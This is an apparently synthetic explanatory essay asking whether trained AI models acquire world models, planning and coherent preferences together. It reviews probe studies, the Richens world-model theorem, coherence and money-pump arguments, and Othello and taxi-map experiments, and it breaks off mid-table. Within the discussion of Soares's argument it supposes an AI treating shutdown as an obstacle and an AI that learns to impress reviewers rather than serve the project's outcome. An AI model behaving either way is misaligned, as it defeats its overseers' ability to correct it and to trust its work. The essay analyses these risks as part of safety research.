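# Do planning, world modeling and coherent preferences come bundled in trained models?

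## What are the ingredients of agency, and what would it mean for them to be bundled?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts to bring something about. In the classic account, it has a model of the world, an ability to plan in that model, and stable preferences that the plans serve. These three ingredients can occur separately. Humans have all of them, more or less, but many simpler systems have only one.

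A weather model takes today's temperatures, pressures and winds and computes tomorrow's. Its predictions are often very good, but it has no goal. A thermostat has a target temperature and switches the heating on below it and off above it. It has no model of the room, so it can't predict how long the room will take to warm up. A route finder plans, in a sense, by searching a map for the fastest way to a destination, but the driver chooses the destination, and the search would work equally well for any other.

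Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are harder to classify because they learn from enormous amounts of text and no engineer decides which ingredients they get. They might acquire all of them together as they get larger and their training changes, or have one without the others. This matters for safety because many worries about advanced AI concern systems that understand their situation, plan ahead and pursue their own goals.

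### World models, planning and preferences

A world model is information inside a system that lets it predict how its environment changes, including in response to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers also use the term more loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu separates passive models, which learn regularities by observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds when an agent does something. A planner needs an action-conditioned model, so a passive one, such as a weather model, is not enough.

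*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of an environment's transition function whose error stays below a stated bound. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after an agent takes action a in state s.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a weaker definition. They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in a form that a simple function can extract, and they leave aside the effects of actions. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas distinguishes a "map", which captures static structure, from an "orrery" (after the clockwork models of the planets), which captures change over time, and a "simulator", which incorporates physical laws. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use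 of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adopts these terms. A network that contains only a map does not meet the definition used here, although a map may well be part of something that does.

Li and colleagues are stricter in another respect, because they care how a system arrives at its predictions. They would not count a giant lookup table as a model of tic-tac-toe, even if a program could use it to predict every next position. Richens and colleagues count any information from which one can recover the transition probabilities, however the system stores it. The same network could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

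Planning means choosing what to do now by working out which sequence of steps reaches a goal. *From Tokens to States* (2026) sets out the textbook version, in which a system queries the transition function for the result of a possible action in its current state, then queries it again from the resulting state, building up an imagined course of events before it acts. Anything that acts has a policy, a rule that leads from its situation to an action, but only some systems choose their actions by planning. A chess player who answers a familiar opening from memory has a good policy for those moves but is not planning. Planned and memorized moves can look identical from the outside. Language models complicate this further because they may write a plan out or do latent planning, which takes place inside the network's activations and does not appear in the text.

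An agent's preferences are coherent when its choices are consistent enough for a single ranking or utility function to describe them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) uses two standard conditions from decision theory. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If both hold over a finite set of outcomes, one can give each outcome x a number U(x), its utility, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage.

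The size of the utilities starts to matter when choices involve gambles. An expected utility maximizer values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 10 is worth 5. This calculation combines probabilities from the world model with utilities from the preferences. Whether a rational agent must satisfy all these conditions is disputed. So-called coherence theorems are used to argue that it must, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many decision theorists do not accept completeness as a requirement.

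Coherence is also easy to achieve when preferences cover few outcomes. A utility function that falls as the room moves away from the target temperature could describe the thermostat perfectly well. Coherence becomes demanding only when preferences cover a wide range of outcomes on one scale, such as money, human lives, changes in the law and the system's own survival. It also matters how the preferences are measured. Stated preferences are the answers a model gives when asked what it prefers, while revealed preferences are the choices it makes when those choices affect what it does next.

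Together the ingredients should produce goal-directed behavior. Psychologists contrast this with habit, which runs automatically and responds little when the outcome loses its value. Writers on AI safety have often used "goal-directedness" to mean success at achieving a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that this fails to separate goal-directedness from capability. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their scale runs from 0, the performance of random choices, to 1, the performance the system would reach if it made full use of its abilities. A clumsy builder of block towers that does its best scores 1, higher than a skilled builder that measures the blocks carelessly, even if the skilled builder's tower is taller. Because the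 goal is given, a system could score very high without stable preferences of its own, by taking up whatever task the user types in.

### Other ways to divide agency

The forum essay *Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) divides agency into four parts: goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity. For example, someone making tea wants a cup of tea, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that the first step is to go downstairs. This division adds the means of acting to the classic account, and it treats general knowledge and knowledge of one's present circumstances as a single part.

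The ingredients of agency can be split among different people or systems. A person who hires a management consultant keeps the goals and the ability to act, while the consultant provides the planning and some of the understanding. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the goals, which are the patient's. The law gives a publicly traded firm the goal of shareholder value, and a board of directors plans for it. Cotton-Barratt concludes that some AI systems could offer useful plans for achieving a user's goals without having goals of their own in any meaningful sense.

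That claim is about which designs are possible, and it is little evidence of what training tends to produce. The essay allows that the parts may form an "intertwined mess" in a single agent, and that strong general planning may be difficult to build without accidentally producing some goal-directedness. In a later comment, the author conceded that the essay raises many more questions than it answers.

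Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agency along seven dimensions: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, so a system has a profile of capacities rather than simply being an agent or not. For example, a sponge larva swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef without planning, and a robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room. But they also call the capacities a connected "functional kind", because a system that has them together can pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances. If so, any process that selects for results, whether evolution or training, might favor the whole set. This is a reason to expect the ingredients to appear together, though it is far from showing that they must.

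*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead divides agency into preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, and deliberately excludes intelligence. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency. The choice of division partly determines which ingredients can be found separately, because a scheme that counts planning as part of "intelligence" cannot describe a system that understands a great deal but plans badly.

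### How a language model comes to have any of this

An engineer who builds a route finder writes the map, the search procedure and the destination box as separate pieces of software, and can remove any of them. A neural network is not obviously divided into such parts. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Given an input, the layers compute a series of intermediate numbers, called activations. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes.

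The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train language models in stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. As Zhu observes, this text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so learning some of the regularities behind them would help the model predict it.

Post-training is the training that comes after pretraining. Developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples, such as good responses to instructions. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others, based on human judgments or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To turn a model into an agent that can browse the web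 or edit files, developers surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools and memory.

Scale means the size of a model, usually its number of weights, and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. For years, capability rose mostly through larger training runs. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, more of the gains were coming from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Two models of different ability may therefore differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes any difference in their planning or preferences.

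Pretraining may supply the world model, and reinforcement learning may add the planning and the preferences, at least roughly. This is a guess based on what each stage rewards, and post-training adjusts a network that pretraining has already shaped.

### Three meanings of "bundled"

In the strictest sense, bundling is logical necessity, meaning that nothing can have one ingredient without having another. Evidence for this has to come from definitions or proofs, and a single counterexample refutes it. The weather model shows that prediction doesn't require goals. Planning, however, as defined above, needs predictions about where steps lead, so it needs a world model almost by definition, although that model could sit outside the planner, as the route finder's map does. Richens and colleagues argue for the less obvious claim that competence at a sufficiently varied set of goals requires a world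 model. Proofs of this type rely on assumptions, and whether real language models satisfy them is an empirical question.

A weaker claim is that the ingredients correlate across models, so models with more of one tend to have more of another. Researchers test this by measuring the ingredients in many models, but two unrelated abilities may correlate because both improve as models get larger. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) warns that common statistical summaries of benchmark scores fail to separate scale from capability. Comparing models of similar size helps, but many models descend from the same base model or learn from much the same text, so twenty models may amount to far fewer independent observations. A correlation also describes only the models developers have built so far, and a new training method could break it.

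Finally, the ingredients might share machinery, so that changing one changes the other. Researchers have to intervene to test this, for example by training a model to plan better and checking whether its preferences shift, or by disabling part of the network and seeing which abilities suffer. The second method comes from the study of brain injuries, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. A double dissociation, in which one lesion damages planning but spares preferences and another does the opposite, would be evidence of separate machinery. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) sets a similar standard for its own comparison of mechanisms, requiring that removing one hurt the matching function more than the others, so a general drop in performance does not count. Even a double dissociation is not quite conclusive, since the psychologists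 David Plaut and Tim Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network can produce one without separate modules.

A dissociation is any case in which one ingredient is present without another, or improves while another does not. One clear case disproves the claim that one ingredient requires the other, but the two can still be correlated despite several exceptions.

These distinctions matter to a developer who wants a strong planner with no preferences of its own. If planning logically requires such preferences, building one is impossible. If the two merely correlate, the usual training method probably won't produce one, but a different method might. If they share machinery, trying to train the preferences away may also damage the planning.

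### Finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it

Much of the evidence on world models, and nearly all the direct evidence on shared machinery, comes from studying the internal activity of networks. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs whose correct label they know, such as the position of the pieces on a game board, and record the activations. They then fit a simple formula, often a linear one, that predicts the label from the activations, and test it on new inputs. If the probe predicts well, the information is decodable.

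Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* why a probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property of interest. A flexible enough probe may also compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model, or fit noise. One check is a control task, in which researchers assign the labels at random and train the probe again. If it does nearly as well on the random labels, its original success is little evidence that the model represents the property.

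Passing that check doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network whose activations at some layer fall into two groups. The first group contains a perfect world model, but all later layers take input only from the second. A probe would find the world model every time, even though the world model would have no effect on what the network does.

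To test whether a model uses the information, researchers change it and watch the output. In an early example from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked whether a review was favorable. Fixing the activation at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. Other methods erase the direction in the activations that a probe relies on, or copy the relevant activations from one input into the processing of another.

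How accurately a probe can read information from a model's activations does not reliably show whether the model uses that information. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe can read the count accurately from some activations even though swapping them does not change the answer. It also reports activations that do change the answer when swapped, although a probe recovers little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise concludes that many of the features a probe relies on are readouts that do not drive behavior.

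Interventions have their own weaknesses. If researchers erase a piece of information and behavior stays the same, the network may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer. Barez and colleagues caution that pushing activations in a chosen direction may affect several features at once, which is a more serious problem for claims about bundling. If an experimenter tries to alter a model's preferences and its planning changes too, the two may share machinery, or the intervention may have altered separate features for each.

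## Does theory say that one ingredient requires another?

Interventions on a network show only how that network works, so we need a proof to show that every system with one ingredient must also have another. A theorem now links success at goals to world models, although its assumptions are strong. A much older argument links competence to coherent preferences. People in AI safety have often treated this argument as a theorem, but it depends on premises that are open to doubt.

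### From goals to world models

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that reacts quickly to what it senses could behave intelligently without storing any picture of its surroundings. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a general agent, meaning one that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, must contain enough information to predict what its actions do.

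The conditions are that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, that the agent observes the state fully, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other eventually, so no mistake is permanent.

The agent is just a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A simple goal is a state to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, which the agent must complete in order, or a set of alternatives, any of which will do. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

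For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible robot would get the machine fixed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time. Nothing else about the agent matters, including its design, its training and whether its choices satisfy any axioms of rationality.

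Given all this, the agent's behavior alone fixes an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P. For any n above 1, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals and as its failure rate falls.

The proof is a procedure for producing the estimate. For example, a robot might be near a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut again. A researcher who doesn't know that figure and can't look inside the robot can estimate it by giving the robot a series of goals. For each goal, the robot must push the door 100 times and choose whether to aim for at most k openings or more than k. It must first show its choice by turning left for "at most k" or right for "more than k".

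When k is 60, "at most 60" has only about a 2% chance of success, so a competent robot turns right. When k is 80, "at most 80" has about a 99% chance, so it turns left. The chance passes 50% between k = 69, where it is about 45%, and k = 70, where it is about 54%. An ideal robot therefore switches from right to left when k reaches 70, and the researcher divides 70 by 100 to get 0.7. The estimate depends only on the first turn, so the robot never has to touch the door.

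This reasoning relies heavily on the assumption that the robot can always get back to the door. Because the goals have no deadline, the robot will eventually complete its 100 pushes, and the number that succeed depends only on the door. If the robot could get stuck on the way or run out of time, its choice would also depend on those risks.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 can pick the worse option when the odds are close, but not when they are far apart. In this example it would still have to switch at 69, 70 or 71. The theorem's guarantee is looser because it covers every case. Each push adds two sub-goals and the opening turn adds one, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201, for which the bound is about 0.05. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound is about 0.14 with 100 pushes and 0.014 with 10,000. An agent that usually fails at very long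 goals may therefore still need an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on one push in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent with 100 pushes would be about 0.003, which is larger than the probability of 0.001. Such an agent could meet every requirement without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one. This seems important for safety, since the rare outcomes of an action are often the ones people worry about.

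Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the recipe on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents did not meet the theorem's main assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The recipe still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the recipe to work in practice, at least in an environment this small.

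An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), proves less than this, though it is often credited with much the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimizes a system's disorder must act deterministically. A controller that takes the same action in every state is deterministic, but it contains essentially no model of the system.

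The newer theorem is limited too, because it shows only that the information exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and the recipe would extract a world model from it, even though the table never looks ahead. Such a table would be impossibly large for any interesting environment, so a real system presumably compresses the information somehow, and planning is one way to do that. This is a plausible guess about real systems, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

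### Which agents escape the theorem

This result does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose one action opens a door with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. An agent whose goal is to have the door open at the next step only needs to pick the better action, and it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. With longer goals, the agent must compare chains of events, so the sizes of the probabilities matter.

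A second theorem, published in 2024 by some of the same researchers, shows that agents need a causal model of their environment if they have to cope with changes in it. An agent that only has to handle new goals in a fixed environment can do without parts of that model. For example, if two features of the environment always change together, it doesn't need to know which causes the other. So world models can be more or less complete, and how complete an agent's model must be depends on what the agent has to do.

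The original assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random fit real systems especially poorly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both. Allowing randomness makes the estimate less accurate and requires the failure rate to be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could flip a coin each time it faced a choice between "at most k" and "more than k". It would always get at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. With 100 pushes, a 70% door and δ = 0.2, the error bound rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08.

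The result for partial observability holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, so that it never learns where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof only require the agent to judge correctly, at the start, which option is more likely. After its opening move, it can wander at random until it has made all its attempts. It could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had.

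This result depends on the goals being about the true state of the world. If goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be perfect without any information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much of this information one could recover in cases between these extremes, and notes that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. People do give AI agents goals about the real world, such as fixing a bug in a program, but training can only reward what is observed, so it is hard to say which version of the theorem fits a trained language model.

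The same paper also has a result that assumes much less about the agent. Its simplest goals offer a choice between just two sequences, such as three successful pushes in a row or one failed push. If an ideal robot prefers to try for three successes rather than one failure, but one failure rather than four successes, the door must open between 68% and 72% of the time. Longer runs narrow the range. This makes the theorem somewhat more relevant to real agents, which might be good at many simple goals without being good at every goal of a given depth.

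Even so, language models don't clearly satisfy the remaining assumptions. A deleted file may be impossible to recover, other people change a software project while an agent works on it, and people don't give agents goals quite like those in the proof. The theorem does make it unsurprising that a capable agent has a world model. Experiments, including those that use probes, are needed to find out how accurate these world models are in practice.

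### Why a world model doesn't imply goals

None of these results shows that a world model requires goals. The weather model has a world model and no goals, and one could build the same kind of system for any environment by copying the transition probabilities that the recipe extracts into a table. The table would predict the effects of actions without taking any actions itself.

Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as completing a set of three inferences. Planning derives behavior from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behavior and a world model. The theorem derives the world model from the agent's behavior and goals. A world model alone therefore determines neither the goal nor the behavior.

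The theorem also has little to do with an agent's own preferences, because somebody else supplies the goals. The robot at the door tries for few openings or many, depending on what it is asked to do, and this flexibility makes the extraction possible. An agent that insisted on one goal of its own, whatever the request, would fail most of the tests. The agent in the theorem might have preferences that don't interfere with the goals it is given, but the proof doesn't require any.

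### From competence to coherent preferences

A separate tradition tries to show that any competent agent will have coherent preferences. It begins with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. An agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if one can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility. Two of the axioms are completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity (its preferences don't run in circles), now applied to lotteries. The other two hold for any lotteries X, Y and Z:

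- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Independence means that someone who prefers Rome to Oslo should also prefer a 10% chance of Rome to a 10% chance of Oslo, if the other 90% is the same in both cases. Continuity means that any outcome, however terrible, is worth risking for a gain if the chance of it is small enough. The theorem does not imply that agents satisfy the axioms or that they should.

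The usual reason for expecting coherent preferences is the money pump. Suppose a traveler prefers Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome and Rome to Lisbon, and will pay $10 to swap a ticket for a preferred one. Starting with a ticket to Lisbon, the traveler swaps it for Rome, then Rome for Madrid, then Madrid for Lisbon. The traveler now has the original ticket and $30 less, and would lose another $30 each time the cycle repeated.

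This is a dominated strategy, meaning that it leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The coherence argument generalizes from such cases. Its first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be described as maximizing expected utility. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't pursue such strategies. The conclusion is that these systems will be expected utility maximizers. Many writers went on to argue that such systems would pursue goals, gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

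### Does a utility function imply goals?

Even if a powerful AI will maximize expected utility, that may imply little about how it behaves. Rohin Shah pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let U(h, a) be 1 if the system would take action a after h, and 0 if it wouldn't. The system then gets the maximum utility at every step, and any system that behaved differently would get less.

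The trick works for both a robot that twitches at random and the traveler. If the traveler's utility function assigns 1 to each of those swaps, then losing $3,000 maximizes it. Any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories, so someone who learns only that an AI has one can't infer that it will gather resources, or that it has any goal in the ordinary sense. Shah was objecting specifically to the step from intelligence to goal-directedness, and he treated the possibility that people will build goal-directed systems on purpose as a separate matter.

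One reply is that this choice of utility function is a cheat, because nobody who uses the money pump argument has preferences over sequences of ticket swaps in mind. If the traveler cares about money and destinations, and not about the swapping itself, the loss is real. More generally, if a system values a resource only for what it can get with it, wasting that resource is evidence of incoherence. This reply seems right, and it gives the argument content again. But it adds the premise that the system cares about outcomes of a certain type, which needs support from outside the theorem.

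Training might provide the support. Reinforcement learning often grades results, and a policy that goes around in circles wastes time and scores badly. Such training would be unlikely to produce a system that valued going in circles for its own sake. The case for goals would then depend on how developers train AI and on how strong the evidence is about what that training does.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence creates some pressure toward goal-directedness but doesn't strictly require it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. This pressure might act on a system that already has some goals, because the system loses something whenever its other habits get in the way of those goals, and so has a reason to change those habits. The pressure is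 much harder to see in a system that starts with no goals.

### Must a competent agent have complete preferences?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputes an earlier step. He reviewed the theorems that writers on AI had cited to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them implies this. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns both dominated strategies and preferences, but it assumes that the preferences are complete and transitive.

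Completeness is the weak point. An agent that has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may not prefer either. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. The agent can have this gap even if it must pick one, because it can pick arbitrarily.

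A money pump can also exploit such gaps. Suppose the agent has the egg and $100. It has no preference between this and the album, so it might accept a swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg without the $100, so it might then swap the album for the egg alone. It has now lost $100 for nothing. Unlike the traveler, it wasn't acting on a preference at either step and could have refused.

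Thornley proposes that the agent follow a systematic policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg with the $100 then keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the $100. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones.

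The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't work without it.

This objection is compatible with Shah's because the two use different kinds of utility function. Shah can describe any behavior with a utility function because we can always fit one to the agent's full history of choices, including which offers it had turned down before. Thornley holds that an agent with incomplete preferences has no utility function, meaning that no numbers assigned to the egg, the album and the money can capture how the agent compares them. Thornley's kind is the useful one for predicting what the agent will do next, so his objection is more damaging to the original argument.

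Some critics of Thornley object to his title, *There are no coherence theorems*, as misleading, because the theorems he lists are real and do concern coherence in some sense. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy goes further, finding completeness quite reasonable and asking for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system that lacks it and "doesn't seem very dumb". One possible answer is a system for which comparing every pair of options would take more computation than it was worth. Markets are another useful comparison, since economists have long known that an efficient market need not behave like a single agent with one utility function.

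A better reply, I think critics would agree, concerns the assumption that the agent knows which trades are coming.

Real agents rarely do. Thornley answers that a loss caused by ignorance isn't a sign of defective preferences, which is fair as a point about rationality. But training penalizes losses whatever their cause, so it might push a system toward clearer rankings. Under the policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the $100 also reliably keeps the album when someone offers the egg alone, as if it preferred the album. As it makes more choices, an agent with many gaps in its preferences could come to look from outside like one with fewer.

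The inference from competence to a single utility function is therefore a claim about what training and experience tend to do, and it must be tested on actual models. Richens and colleagues avoid the axioms and say that current agents don't satisfy them.

### From long-horizon tasks to wanting

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, gives a more direct argument from competence to goals. He was replying to people who thought those worried about AI agents should be reassured that language models didn't seem to want much. Models at the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and Soares argued that this weakness and their apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact.

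A long project in the real world never goes quite as planned. Parts arrive late, an experiment gives a surprising result, or a competitor gets there first. To finish such a project, a system must keep returning to the same target after each obstacle instead of drifting toward something else. This is all Soares means by wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about the system's feelings or internal workings. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

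He adds, with less argument, that the target needn't be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. A system that was very good at getting past obstacles but had the wrong target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The essay's title claims only a correlation, but in the text Soares goes further and writes that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". That is nearly true by his definition of wanting, but the definition also covers cases that nobody finds alarming. For example, if a user asks a language model agent to book a venue, and it tries a second venue when the first is full, it has kept to a target despite an obstacle. The user can also change what the agent "wants"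 by typing a new request, such as asking for a refund instead, which it will pursue just as persistently.

The worry about AI also requires targets that persist when the user wants to change them. The argument supports goal-directedness toward a given goal, but gives much less support for stable preferences of the system's own. A defender can reply that how easily people can redirect a system is a separate question, and that a system that wants what its user wants still wants something. Both points are true, but a defender who makes them has conceded most of what the critics were asking for.

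Critics also doubt that the model itself has to have the goal. A person could ask a model each morning which action would best advance a project, carry out the answer and report back the next day. The project might succeed even though the model only answered one question at a time. Soares's side replies that the world is too complicated for the whole plan to be written in advance, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold, and that ongoing process steers the project. This seems true of the person and the model together, but it doesn't settle whether the model alone has a lasting goal.

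What a model comes to aim at may depend on how developers train it. Suppose human reviewers rate each hour of an AI's work on a six-month project by how promising it looks. The AI might come to aim at impressing reviewers rather than at the project's outcome. Rewarding only the final result would push it more toward aiming at that result. It is unclear whether training on hourly ratings could produce equally good work on difficult projects.

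In a critical review that accompanies Soares's essay, Steven Byrnes accepts the basic link but denies that it shows disaster is inevitable. A system could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and the second desire could win when they conflict. Developers might shape its wants so that they don't extend to resisting oversight. They could also keep humans in the loop instead of building fully autonomous systems, despite the economic pressure to build them. Byrnes expects difficulties with each of these options, but none is logically contradictory.

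The table sets out where each implication stands.

| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success at varied multi-step goals requires a world model | Proved, with assumptions | Richens and colleagues; extended by Cifuentes |
| Success at one-step goals requires a world model | Disproved | Picking the better action is enough |
| A world model requires goals | False | A weather model has none |
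| Success at varied goals requires planning | Open for real systems | A giant table could succeed in principle |
| Avoiding dominated strategies requires a single utility function | Argued, and disputed | Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences |
| Having a utility function requires goals | False for utility over histories | Shah's construction |
| Success at long tasks requires keeping to a target | Argued, and close to a definition | Soares |
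| Success at long tasks requires stable preferences of one's own | Open | The user may supply the target |

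## How good are the world models inside trained networks?

Much of the early evidence came from board games, because a researcher always knows the true state of a game and can look for it inside the network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network that learned only from lists of moves in Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. The lists give only the square of each new disc and omit colors and flips, although the legal moves depend on both.

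Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves nearly every time, and a probe could read the state of the board from its activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that even a linear probe works if it is trained on the right labels. The network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, so a linear probe trained on "black" and "white" can miss information that is there. Editing the encoded board by simple arithmetic on the activations gave accurate control over the network's moves, which is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads.

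Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including ones from the Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 families, and found very similar board features in all of them, so the result isn't specific to one network. The study doesn't establish how completely these features represent the board, or whether models learn similar features outside a small game with exact rules.

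### Testing the whole map

One common test of a network that generates game moves is whether its next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues show that a program can score well on this test while containing no information about the board. Their example is a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high, where play continues until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

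Their stricter tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a world, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two different states, some sequence of further moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that covers only the next move can miss the difference.

Suppose a street has five corners, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east. Every trip starts at corner 1, and each move goes one corner east or west. The histories "east" and "east, east, west" both end at corner 2. The compression test checks whether a network allows exactly the same continuations after both, as it must if it has the right map.

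The distinction test uses histories that end in different places. "East" ends at corner 2 and "east, east" ends at corner 3. Both corners allow a move in either direction, so looking at one move doesn't distinguish them, but of the two, only corner 3 allows "west, west". A network with the right map would therefore allow "west, west" after "east, east" and reject it after "east". A network that always offered both directions would never make an illegal suggestion at corners 2, 3 or 4, but it would fail this test whenever it had to tell those corners apart.

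Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi trips in Manhattan and then applied both tests to them. The map had 4,580 intersections, and each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The largest network had 1.5 billion weights.

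All three networks did well on the first tests. Nearly 100% of the next turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time. The first network produced the true shortest route for 97% of trips that were not in its training data.

The researchers then added detours by replacing the network's choice at each turn, with a fixed probability, by a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. They did the same with moves in two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and one on random legal games. In the table, compression is the share of cases in which the network allowed the same continuations after two histories that led to the same state. Distinction is the share of telltale continuations, such as "west, west" above, that the network got right.

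| Training data | Compression | Distinction | Valid sequences with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
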